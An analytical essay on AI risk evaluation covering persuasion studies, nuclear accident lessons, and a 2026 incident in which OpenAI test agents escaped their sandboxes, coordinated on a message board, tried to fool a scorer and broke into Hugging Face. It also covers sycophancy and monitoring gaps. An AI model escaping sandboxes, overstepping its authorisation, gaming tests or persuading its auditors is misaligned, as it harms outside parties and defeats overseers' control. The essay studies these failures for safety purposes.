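*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had enough participants to measure a small effect. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

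The researchers varied personalisation, training and prompting separately. They personalised in three ways. In the first, they put the participant's starting opinion and written reasons for it into the model's instructions. In the second, they trained models on conversations that included this information along with demographic and political details. In the third, they used the same information to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which of several possible replies will shift the participant's opinion most.

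| Change | Added effect on agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Personalisation, all methods combined | 0.4 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Reward model choosing the replies of openly available models | 2.3 |
| Conversation with GPT-4o, compared with reading a 200-word message from it | 2.9 |
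| March 2025 version of GPT-4o, compared with the August 2024 version | 3.5 |

Personalisation made models more persuasive (the interval for its effect is 0.22 to 0.64 points), but no method added more than one point. The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points, so tailoring made a model about 5% more persuasive. A campaign could get the same benefit by talking to about 5% more people.

The reward model result also matters for who could build a persuasive system. A small model that anyone can download became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o when a reward model chose its replies. However, the reward model was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations in which the researchers had measured how much people changed their minds. Such data may be harder to get than the small model.

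### Why the results differ

The two studies conflict less than their main results suggest. The corrected interval from the debates includes the possibility of no effect, so it is compatible with the small benefit in the larger study. The studies used different scales, so their results can't be compared exactly, but the larger study is much better evidence about the size of the effect.

Tailoring may still have mattered more in the debates. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, which left room for few arguments and made the choice of arguments more important. They found no difference in writing style between the debates with and without personal details, and suspect that the details changed which issues GPT-4 raised. A model with more space can raise many issues, one of which may suit the listener by chance. In the larger study, the March 2025 version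 of GPT-4o made more than 25 factual claims per conversation when told to use information.

A model given no personal information at the start still learns about the other person from their replies in a long conversation. The larger study therefore compared a model that had some personal information from the start with one that could pick up part of it along the way.

Results from short fundraising posts give some support to the idea that the space available for a message matters. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed people posts of at most 280 characters from six charities and let them donate a ten-cent bonus. Some posts were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, some were generic, and some were tailored to a very different reader. Tailored posts did better than generic ones in one experiment (642 people) but not in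 the other (658 people), where posts written for the wrong kind of reader did worse. A campaign with inaccurate data about its readers could therefore do worse by tailoring. The pattern is uncertain, though, because Caffier and colleagues also cite studies in which personalised content brought no benefit.

Some of the earlier evidence for tailoring came from different measures. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reported seven sub-studies in which ChatGPT messages matched to traits such as personality or political orientation influenced attitudes and intended behaviour. People's intentions, and their ratings of how persuasive a message is, can differ from what they later think or do. In work on charitable giving reviewed by *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), changes in a chatbot's emotional language and personality affected trust and empathy but did not consistently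 change donations.

### Debate champions and fundraisers

If tailoring adds little, a model might still be dangerous through persuasive skill alone. In December 2025, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* found insufficient evidence of an overall difference between models and people. Stronger evidence came in June 2026 from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues at AISI and the University of Oxford, which they have since updated. It compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

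The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. AI still moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than they did, and it beat 19 professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

The debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have said at each point in their own conversations. This narrowed the gap but did not close it. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of about 50 words, sent after about a minute and a half, it did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The number of factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Because the restriction changed message length, speed and the number of claims together, the effect of the claims cannot be separated from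 the rest, but the number of claims predicted persuasion well among the human persuaders too.

In the last experiment, canvassers and AI asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person over a control conversation, more than three times the canvassers' increase of about 7 pence. This ratio compares the increases, not the total donations.

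None of these experiments compared an AI that had personal details with one that lacked them, so they cannot show how much tailoring adds. They do show that a model can out-persuade experts without tailoring its arguments. To change opinions, the AI was instructed to provide information, and its advantage over people was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological groups examined. Tailoring helps only if different people respond to different arguments, so it can add less to a method that already works on nearly everyone.

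A campaign may gain more from choosing whom to contact than from tailoring what it says. In the 2025 study, the most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt moved people by 15.9 points on average, but moved those who were initially opposed by 26.5. Part of the difference may be because opponents have more room to move. Even so, a campaign that used personal data only to find its opponents could gain far more than the 0.4 points from tailoring messages.

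### The listener's time

All these figures come from paid participants. Outside a study, a model can write a million conversations cheaply, but people still have to read them. The conversations in the 2026 experiments on opinions lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few voters may give a stranger that long on housing policy. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that platforms can keep automated accounts out, and that messages tend to differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are.

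In September 2026, the researchers recontacted participants in their experiments on opinions. Among those who answered, AI had originally moved opinions by 12.9 points. Suppose a campaign contacts everyone in a country and 2% complete a conversation. If those conversations had the same effect, they would move the country's average opinion by about 0.26 points. Tailoring that added 0.43 points to the effect of each conversation would raise the national figure by less than 0.01 points, while doubling participation to 4% would raise it by another 0.26.

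The same arithmetic suggests how experiments might underestimate the effect of personal data. If using the data persuaded slightly more people to start or finish a conversation, raising participation from 2% to 2.07%, it would help the campaign as much as tailoring the arguments. Studies that pay people to attend can't detect this effect. A stronger test would send tailored and untailored invitations to people who have no reason to reply, then count how many reply and how many change their minds.

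In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a model about relationships on five consecutive days. The model remembered earlier sessions for some people, had a summary of their answers to a long questionnaire for others, and had neither for the rest. Repeated use changed how close people felt to the model, and how useful and competent they found it, more than personalisation did. Personalisation did affect how people sought advice and shared information. The study did not test persuasion, but it suggests that repeated contact deserves at least as much attention as personal data.

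### Catastrophe or slower harm?

Tailoring messages to individuals plays a minor role in mass political persuasion. Skill at persuasion matters more, and reach probably matters most. An evaluator who tested only whether a model argues better with a personal profile would get a reassuring result without having tested the combination of skill and reach.

The measured effects also fade. By the follow-up, five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on donations was no longer detectable. The 2025 study found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

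A shift of a few points can decide a close vote even if it later fades, as long as it comes at the right time. To reach OpenAI's severity threshold, persuasion would also require a large audience, a narrow margin, opponents who don't use the same tools, and a winner who then causes the disaster. None of the experiments tests those conditions. The experiments are much better evidence for concern about elections and public debate than for classing persuasion with engineered pandemics.

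The case for a slower harm is stronger, and it depends on whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. If each conversation added its full effect, and the effects faded at the rates seen so far, a year of monthly conversations could move someone by more than 30 points. That estimate is probably far too high, because later conversations would repeat old arguments and reach people who had already moved. But nobody has tested this, and many people already talk to chatbots every week.

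Inaccuracy is part of this harm. In the 2025 study, the March version of GPT-4o was more persuasive when told to use information, but 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to be what persuades people, since telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive. Falsehoods increase as the model makes more claims, and the audience doesn't filter them out. In the 2026 experiments, people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false. Developers could also gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone had equal access to the models.

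The studies provide the least evidence about persuasion aimed at one particular person. A fraudster who imitates someone's employer needs to know who the employer is, so personal information may be essential to that fraud even though it isn't essential to an argument about taxes. Hackenburg and colleagues also raise the possibility that a misaligned AI could influence the people who audit it. It would need to persuade only the few people with the power to approve its release, and it might have months of their messages to learn from. An average over thousands of strangers discussing public policy is poor evidence about that case. To test it, evaluators would have to measure how often the same model gets a flawed result approved with and without the reviewer's past correspondence.

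## What threat lists missed

Testing a listed combination of capabilities can show how dangerous it is, but not whether the list prioritized the right hazards. Judging that requires comparing the list with what later went wrong. AI developers have published frontier safety frameworks only since 2023, so their record is short. Nuclear engineers have a longer record, which includes a serious accident that a published study had partly foreseen.

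### The small leak at Three Mile Island

A nuclear reactor needs cooling water even after it shuts down, because the fuel keeps producing heat. In the early 1970s, American regulators worried most about a sudden break in a large pipe. After such a break, the pressure falls at once, and automatic pumps flood the core with a large volume of water. In a small leak the pressure stays high, so operators need different pumps that can force in a smaller flow against that pressure.

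The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then published the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which pointed to different priorities. A team led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT and the government official Saul Levine drew fault trees, diagrams that trace how several failures could combine to cause a meltdown, and estimated how likely each combination was. They concluded that small leaks mattered more than large ones.

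On 28 March 1979, pumps in one of the cooling circuits failed at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened to relieve the rising pressure, as it should have, but then stuck open, and the reactor began to lose water. A light in the control room showed only that the controls had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. The high-pressure pumps started automatically, but the operators thought the system was filling up with water and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The leak lasted more than two hours, and part of the core melted. If the operators had left the pumps alone, the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open.

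The study's specialists had named the right kind of accident four years ahead, but not the mistake that made it serious. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short account by the agency's historian Thomas Wellock, credits the study with identifying both small leaks and operator error as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. A longer NRC history agrees that the study recognised small leaks as a possible cause of core damage, but points out that none of its accident sequences included operators turning off pumps they needed because they misread an instrument. The study had also analysed a reactor from a different manufacturer.

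Naming the kind of accident should have been enough to make it a priority. By 1979, American power reactors had run for more than 400 reactor-years in total, long enough that the study's own figures made an accident like this one something to expect. (A fault with a 1 in 400 chance in each reactor-year has a 63% chance of happening at least once in 400 of them.)

It did not become a priority partly because the study had lost much of its authority. Its executive summary presented very low accident probabilities with more confidence than the data allowed. A review led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but criticised the calculations, the summary and the treatment of human error. In January 1979, two months before the accident, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary. The agency still said the study offered important insights, but a former official told Wellock that the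 withdrawal had a "chilling effect" on the staff. The critics were right about the uncertainty, but the finding about small leaks did not depend on the exact probabilities.

Working plants had provided warnings too. In September 1977, the same type of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also interfered with the emergency pumps. They were luckier because the reactor was running at only 9% of full power and they stopped the leak after about 20 minutes. More than a year before Three Mile Island, an engineer at the company that had built both reactors wrote that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core. Neither the company nor the NRC told other plants what their operators should do.

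The presidential commission that investigated the accident linked the attention to large pipe breaks to the plant managers' surprise at how much hydrogen the damaged core produced. One commissioner disagreed in *Supplemental View by Thomas H. Pigford*. He argued that an analysis of a break of any size would predict large amounts of hydrogen if it assumed that emergency cooling was cut as far as the operators cut it. He thought engineers had "analyzed and predicted" this type of accident but had paid too little attention to the operators' ability to defeat the safety system.

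Pigford also defended the rule that governed safety analyses, which engineers called the single-failure criterion. Despite its name, it required a plant's owner to assume at least three failures: the fault that started the accident, the loss of either the external or the internal power supply, and the breakdown of whichever active component would make things worst. This was a fairly demanding test of combinations, but it combined only equipment failures, and at Three Mile Island people switched off equipment that was working. If Pigford was right, the analysts needed to combine a small fault with a human mistake, and a longer list of pipe breaks would not have helped.

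### How agents in a test attacked Hugging Face

The best-documented AI case occurred in July 2026, when AI agents taking a test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The test, ExploitGym, gives a model a program with a known flaw and asks it to exploit that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, or "flag". OpenAI ran it on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never intended to release. Tens of thousands of agents took part, each of which was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do.

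The trouble had begun two months earlier, during training. The table follows the timeline in OpenAI's technical report and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a note for other agents in an internal service that they all share |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team notices some of this activity |
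| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, which they allow to continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocks out the shared service, and OpenAI finds that they had taken control of it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and regain internet access |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
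| 19–21 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity, connects it to Hugging Face and says so publicly |

OpenAI let outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

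That is 58%, but the figure understates how readily agents joined, because many of the 1,200 had finished their runs before the attack began or started later. Of the 533 that had already been on the board for several hours, more than 90% took part. But most of the tens of thousands of agents in the test never found the board.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also used a few other people's accounts on other services. On 19 July they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. The damage was tiny compared with OpenAI's severity threshold, so the case matters mainly as an example of how such an attack can start.

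### What the agents were looking for

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models had broken in to get the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues reached a different conclusion after reading the agents' messages and their chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they had to exploit could not be exploited. Within hours of setting up the board, agents worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the published ExploitGym paper and expected the automated scorer to check whether they had obtained the flag by the intended route, so they began looking for a way to fool this check. Hugging Face might hold records of other ExploitGym runs, which could show how the scorer worked.

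OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. An agent could have passed by submitting its flag, so the attack did not raise the scores.

In its later account, OpenAI accepts that most agents already had the flag, but still describes looking up solutions online as a primary cause of the incident. A developer that believed agents were looking up solutions might try to prevent a repeat by keeping answer keys off the internet, but this would not have stopped agents that already had the answers and were looking for information about the scorer.

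Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause on either account. The 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

The agents' written reasoning is useful but not conclusive evidence of what they were aiming at. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on AI systems that they describe as often unreliable. They could not run the main model. OpenAI also chose which dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, although they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

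People also disagree about how alarming the behaviour was. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical review, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. That is consistent with the absence of deliberate damage, but it fits less well with the transcripts, in which many agents wrote that the attack was unauthorised and then joined it. One had stopped because the plan would harm a real company's systems, but went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. The agents did not need malice to carry out the attack, so its absence is limited reassurance.

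### Warnings that did not stop the test

OpenAI already used automated monitors to check models' chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour. The monitors covered many of its most advanced training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also found that running the model with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions can make it over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test.

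The estimate probably overstates the monitors' performance somewhat, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with knowledge of the incident, and behaviour is easier to detect once you know what it looks like. Still, the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, so even a weaker monitor would have had plenty of evidence to find.

An alert also has to lead somebody to act. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on others. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym agents using an improvised message board, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the run. A week later, the leaders who dealt with the damaged service did not know about the board or how much the agents were communicating. The repair happened to erase the messages, and OpenAI restarted the tests.

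As with Davis-Besse, somebody in the organisation had seen a milder version of the accident, but the people who could have prevented the next one did not learn what it meant. OpenAI has since tightened its rules, and for the most severe alerts it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### What OpenAI's framework had foreseen

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had described much of this danger in April 2025, warning that cyber skill and long-range autonomy together might let a model get past sandboxes and monitoring. But autonomy remained a research category, with no threshold.

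A threshold for autonomy might not have prevented the intrusion. It would have required OpenAI to measure how long its models could pursue a goal without direction, and perhaps to prepare for the result. But OpenAI already knew that its models were capable of long attacks. It had treated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity, and similar models had completed attacks on simulated networks in government tests. OpenAI also had safeguards that worked fairly well, but it had no rule that applied them to this kind of test.

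The framework ties most safeguards to particular stages of a model's life. For a model that is High in cybersecurity, OpenAI required protection against misuse only before external release, and protection against a misaligned model only before large-scale internal deployment. A research model that the company was testing and never planned to release doesn't clearly fit either stage. Tens of thousands of agents arguably amount to a large internal deployment, but the company was running them as a test, and under the framework evaluators are supposed to test a version of the model that almost never refuses.

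That request makes sense for most tests. A chatbot that answers questions about viruses during an evaluation can't release one. A cyber evaluation is different because the model can already use a computer, and only the sandbox keeps the test from becoming a real attack. The framework treats such evaluations as a way to learn about a danger, but this one also created that danger.

The framework also left out cooperation between agents on separate tasks. It mentions that a model might collude with the models that oversee it, but its account of a cyberattack concerns what "a model" can do. In July the agents pooled their work. One found passwords, posted them and then discovered a way in. Another reproduced this and shared it on the board, and hundreds more copied it. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't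 have reached alone. Some experiments required an agent to ruin its own chance of completing its task so that other agents could learn from the result, which a lone agent could not have arranged.

Evaluators who test each agent separately could therefore underestimate what a group can do, though it isn't clear by how much. The agents often interfered with each other, they never found a general method of fooling the scorer, and the investigators could not tell how much of the coordination helped. To find out, OpenAI would have to run the same model on the same tasks with and without a shared channel, in a much better sandbox.

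In its technical report, OpenAI similarly advised other organisations to stop assuming in their threat models that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction or proceeds one step at a time. Agents can combine weaknesses into a route that nobody would notice by assessing each weakness separately. The attack, which involved many agents and many small flaws, thus posed the same problem as a combination of capabilities, which is hard to judge from its parts.

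### A freak event?

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. Each of these seems to have been necessary, but none is unusual by itself, and a developer that runs millions of tasks will have some that are impossible.

Training also contributed to the behaviour. When OpenAI searched old records, it found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings and used improvised channels during training, and that some had received higher scores for doing so. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considered the breach as much a failure of alignment (training models to do what their developers intend) as of security. A list of capabilities covers what a model can do, which OpenAI had measured reasonably well, but the company knew much less about what the model tended to do when it was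 stuck.

Other developers have had similar failures. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left a test environment or faked results. Anadolu Agency reported at the end of July that Anthropic had disclosed that its models broke into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some of them as early as April. Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches. Faking a result is much less serious than attacking a company, but these cases make it hard to treat a model's escape from its test as a one-off.

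On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the three investigators called the incident "absolutely wild" and a major warning shot. OpenAI's framework had contained the relevant sentence for 15 months.

### Harm below the severity bar

The other well-known case began in ordinary use of ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, ten days after publishing the revised framework, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version was sycophantic, telling users what they seemed to want to hear. It flattered them and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

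OpenAI explained on 2 May 2025 that it had combined several changes to the model's training, including a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they seem to have weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The automated tests gave good results, and users in a limited trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

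No capability threshold would have caught this, because the update did not make the model better at anything dangerous. Every version of GPT-4o could flatter people, and the update changed how often it did. The framework also excluded this kind of harm by design. OpenAI had said that its wider safety work dealt with many harms below the severity bar, and that it was still studying how models affect users' emotional well-being. It was therefore working on the subject but had no test for it that could block a release. OpenAI later promised to treat such behaviour problems as grounds for holding back a model.

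In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many people in distress use ChatGPT. It estimated that in a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. About 0.15%, possibly including some of the same people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI had said that month that about 800 million people used ChatGPT each week, so these shares correspond to roughly 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two.

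The figures count people who show signs of distress, and many of them would have been in distress without ChatGPT. Some may have been better off for using it. The estimates are also uncertain, because such conversations are so rare that a small error in detecting them changes the total a good deal.

The harm may still reach OpenAI's bar for severe harm. It would do so if ChatGPT's replies led to a grave injury for 1 in 400 of the 1.2 million people who showed signs of suicidal planning, or 3,000 people. OpenAI's figures don't show whether the true rate is anywhere near this, or whether ChatGPT prevents more injuries than it causes. California's law counts only casualties from a single incident, which would exclude harm spread over many separate conversations, but OpenAI's definition has no such limit.

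The better argument for leaving this harm out of the framework is that it develops slowly and the developer can correct it. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days, which nobody could do with a released pathogen. The argument is weaker for emotional reliance, because a user may depend on a model for months before anyone notices, and may suffer if the company suddenly changes it.

In October 2025, about six months after a public failure, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance, along with mental health emergencies other than suicide and self-harm, to its standard safety tests for future models. The reliance test covers users who show signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. A developer can therefore test for a hazard regularly without adding it to its list of catastrophic risks.

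### Sorting the misses

The lists in these cases failed in different ways, so different changes would have improved them. A hazard may belong to a domain that the list leaves out. The list may cover the domain, but only for a different actor or a different stage of the model's lifecycle. Several things that are already listed, or harmless on their own, may interact in a way that nobody considered. Or the evaluators may have left the harm out deliberately because it seemed too small.

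| Case | Kind of miss | What was already on paper | What people dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Interaction of a small fault with operator error | Small leaks, but not operators shutting off the pumps | Whether attention to large breaks left the staff unprepared |
| Earthquakes and floods at reactors | Absent domain in the 1975 study | Little, until later studies covered them | Whether the 1975 study missed anything important |
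| Hugging Face, 2026 | Wrong stage, and interaction between agents | Cyber skill with autonomy as a threat to sandboxes | Whether it was an outlier, and what the agents were looking for |
| Anthropic's breaches during tests, 2026 | Wrong stage | Cyberattacks | How far they reflect set-up errors |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Harm below the bar | Research on users' emotional well-being | Whether ordinary product testing should have caught it |
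| Emotional reliance | Harm below the bar, or absent domain | The same research | Whether the total harm is really small |

The clearest example of a missing domain comes from nuclear reactors. The 1975 study calculated the risk from failures inside a plant running at full power, and the Lewis review criticised its treatment of earthquakes and fires. In 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima in Japan. A 1990 NRC study of five American plants had already analysed accidents that start with earthquakes and floods. The NRC's history quotes Robert Budnitz, a nuclear specialist who believes that the 1975 study captured every important accident sequence. His view is reasonable for failures that begin inside the plant, but it took later studies to add the others to the list.

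Among the AI cases, emotional reliance comes closest to being a domain missing from the threat lists. OpenAI's 2023 framework had a persuasion category, which covered a model's ability to change what people believe or do, but a person can become dependent on a chatbot without it persuading them of anything.

The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify. OpenAI had planned separate safeguards against a misaligned model in its framework, so the actor was not entirely overlooked, even though most cyber threat models start with a malicious user and this attack had none. The threat lists more clearly missed the stage, because those safeguards were not in force during the test. The lists also missed cooperation between agents, although it is unclear whether the attack would have failed without it.

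The record therefore supports one part of the concentration claim more than critics might expect. Specialists named small leaks as a hazard in 1975 and the combination of cyber skill and autonomy in 2025. The tripwire also worked, in the sense that cyber tests had already shown the models were capable of serious attacks. In both cases, naming the hazard failed to change what people did about it, and a longer list would not obviously have helped.

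Known incidents can make threat lists look better or worse than they are. People find the failures they are equipped to notice. Hugging Face detected its intruders and could publish what it found, but there may be nobody looking for a harm outside the listed domains, so known incidents will underrepresent the domains that lists omit. Incidents also don't show which harms a list prevented. Developers have filtered biological requests since 2025, and nobody has reported an epidemic started with a chatbot's help. The filters may have prevented one, or the danger may have been small anyway, and a record of failures can't show which.

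## Estimating how much a short list leaves out

Past incidents can't show how much risk lies outside a threat list, but we can calculate what would have to be true for the concentration claim to hold. Nobody has measured the probabilities, so these calculations are illustrative, and their inputs are invented unless a source is named.

### How small the unlisted risks would have to be

Suppose a model has 100 abilities, which can form 161,700 sets of three, and specialists have put ten of these triples on a short list. Each listed triple has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, which adds up to an expected 0.1 catastrophes a year. The other 161,690 triples match that total if they average

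0.1 / 161,690 ≈ 0.0000006,

or about 6 in 10 million a year. At this break-even point, half of the risk lies outside the list, even though a listed triple is about 16,000 times as dangerous as the average unlisted one.

The concentration claim requires much more than half of the risk to be on the list. For the list to hold 90% of it, the average risk from an unlisted triple would have to be less than about 7 in 100 million, and for 99%, about 6 in a billion. No test can distinguish between chances this small, and a specialist who calls a threat "practically impossible" could mean any of them. The claim therefore rests on judgement about whether a given set of abilities would get anyone past the obstacles to mass harm.

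Very different situations can also have the same average. The unlisted triples would reach the same total if ten of them were as dangerous as the listed ones and the rest were harmless. Asking whether specialists have overlooked ten serious threats is more useful than asking them to estimate a chance of 6 in 10 million.

Critics of short lists can't rely on the number of combinations alone, because it depends on how finely someone divides up a model's abilities:

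| Number of abilities | Possible triples | Break-even average per unlisted triple, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19,600 | 5 in a million |
| 100 | 161,700 | 6 in 10 million |
| 200 | 1,313,400 | 8 in 100 million |

If an evaluator splits "programming" into ten programming languages, the number of triples grows but the risk stays the same. Triples also overlap. If two abilities on a list of 100 are hazardous together, 98 triples contain that pair, and treating each triple as a separate threat would count the same danger 98 times.

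### Shared bottlenecks

The best defence of a short list is that risk is spread very unevenly across combinations. Most triples, such as translation, chess and recipe writing, would not help anyone cause a catastrophe. The dangerous ones tend to help people overcome the same few obstacles, so the abilities that remove those obstacles matter far more than the rest.

OpenAI reasoned this way in its 2023 framework. It called autonomy a prerequisite for three dangers: a model copying itself out of its developer's control, improving itself, and acquiring resources. It also set its High cyber threshold at finding valuable flaws in well-protected systems. Attackers can already buy less valuable flaws cheaply, so help finding those would not remove a bottleneck.

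If only five of the 100 abilities remove a serious bottleneck, and a catastrophe requires at least two of those five, only 960 triples qualify. If the ten listed triples are among them, the other 950 would need an average chance of catastrophe of about 1 in 10,000 a year to match the list's total risk, around 170 times the earlier break-even figure. Nobody could measure that chance either, but specialists could examine the 960 triples one at a time and give reasons for dismissing each.

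This is a much better argument than the critics' count of combinations, because mass harm does require people to overcome hard obstacles. But it depends on specialists knowing all the abilities that remove those obstacles. If there were a sixth such ability, another 470 triples would meet the condition, and specialists who knew of only five would leave about a third of the dangerous-looking triples unexamined. Which abilities matter can also change over time, as it would in biology if automated laboratories made manual skill less important.

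### What tripwires cover

If many threats share a bottleneck, a tripwire on the ability that removes it can cover even threats nobody has imagined. This was the rationale for OpenAI's 2023 list, which the company based on "any catastrophic risk scenario we could reasonably envision".

Suppose a developer monitors five of the 100 abilities. The other 95 can form 138,415 triples, so the remaining 23,285 triples, or 14.4% of the total, contain at least one monitored ability. If dangerous triples were scattered at random, the monitoring would miss about six in every seven. The developer would have to monitor 21 abilities to cover at least half of all triples.

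OpenAI did not choose its categories at random, however. Monitoring five abilities is enough if and only if every dangerous triple is among the 23,285 that include at least one of them. Threats that require more abilities are easier to cover. A catastrophe that required ten would have a 42% chance of requiring at least one of the five monitored abilities, even if the ten were chosen at random.

The phrase "could reasonably envision" weakens the assurance. OpenAI chose its tripwires to cover the scenarios it had imagined, so they cover a scenario it had not imagined only if that scenario requires the same abilities. The company acknowledged that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive".

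Tripwires can fail even when every ability in a dangerous combination is monitored. OpenAI's 2023 commitments took effect when any one category reached a given level, which is more cautious than waiting for all of them to rise together. But improvements at separate steps multiply, so a combination might become dangerous while each ability stays below its own threshold.

Barnett and Thiergart describe a similar problem, in which a model narrowly fails the test for every component of a dangerous task. It might still pick up the skills it lacks from the instructions and examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. The developer can partly address this by testing combinations of the abilities it monitors. Five abilities form only 26 combinations of two or more, so it could test them all. It could instead lower its thresholds when several abilities rise at once.

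A tripwire must also go off early enough to be useful. Barnett and Thiergart note that a warning ability may appear at the same time as the danger, for instance if one improvement in training produces both. Both may also appear between two rounds of testing. In either case, a developer could learn of the danger only after it had trained the model. That may be soon enough to prevent misuse by customers, but not harm by a model acting on its own inside the company.

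### How often tests miss a listed danger

Even a well-chosen tripwire needs tests sensitive enough to detect when a model crosses it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) describe this problem with a simple mathematical model in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*. They place danger on a scale from 0 to 10 and assign the tests a detection rate, *r*, at each level. The further an AI model has moved past a danger threshold, the more tests could have detected the crossing. If *r* is constant and the AI model is *d* levels past the threshold, the chance that every test has missed the crossing is e^(−*rd*).

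With a threshold at level 5, a model at level 10 and a detection rate of 0.5 per level, the chance of missing the crossing is e^(−2.5), or about 8%. If the developer has few tests for more severe dangers, and the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, the chance rises to about 41%. If the threshold is also well above level 6, the chance can exceed 80%.

Bova and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration. They found it hard to infer real detection rates from the published results of evaluations by METR and another AI safety organisation, Apollo Research. The formula is still useful for comparing two ways to miss a danger. If no test can detect an unlisted hazard, *r* is zero, so the chance of missing it is 100% however severe it becomes.

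Suppose that 90% of the risk is on a developer's list. If its tests miss 8% of that listed risk, about 17% of all the risk would come without warning (the 10% off the list plus about 7% on it). If they miss 41%, about 47% would come without warning, mostly from dangers already on the list. In the second case, the developer would gain more from improving its existing tests than from lengthening its list.

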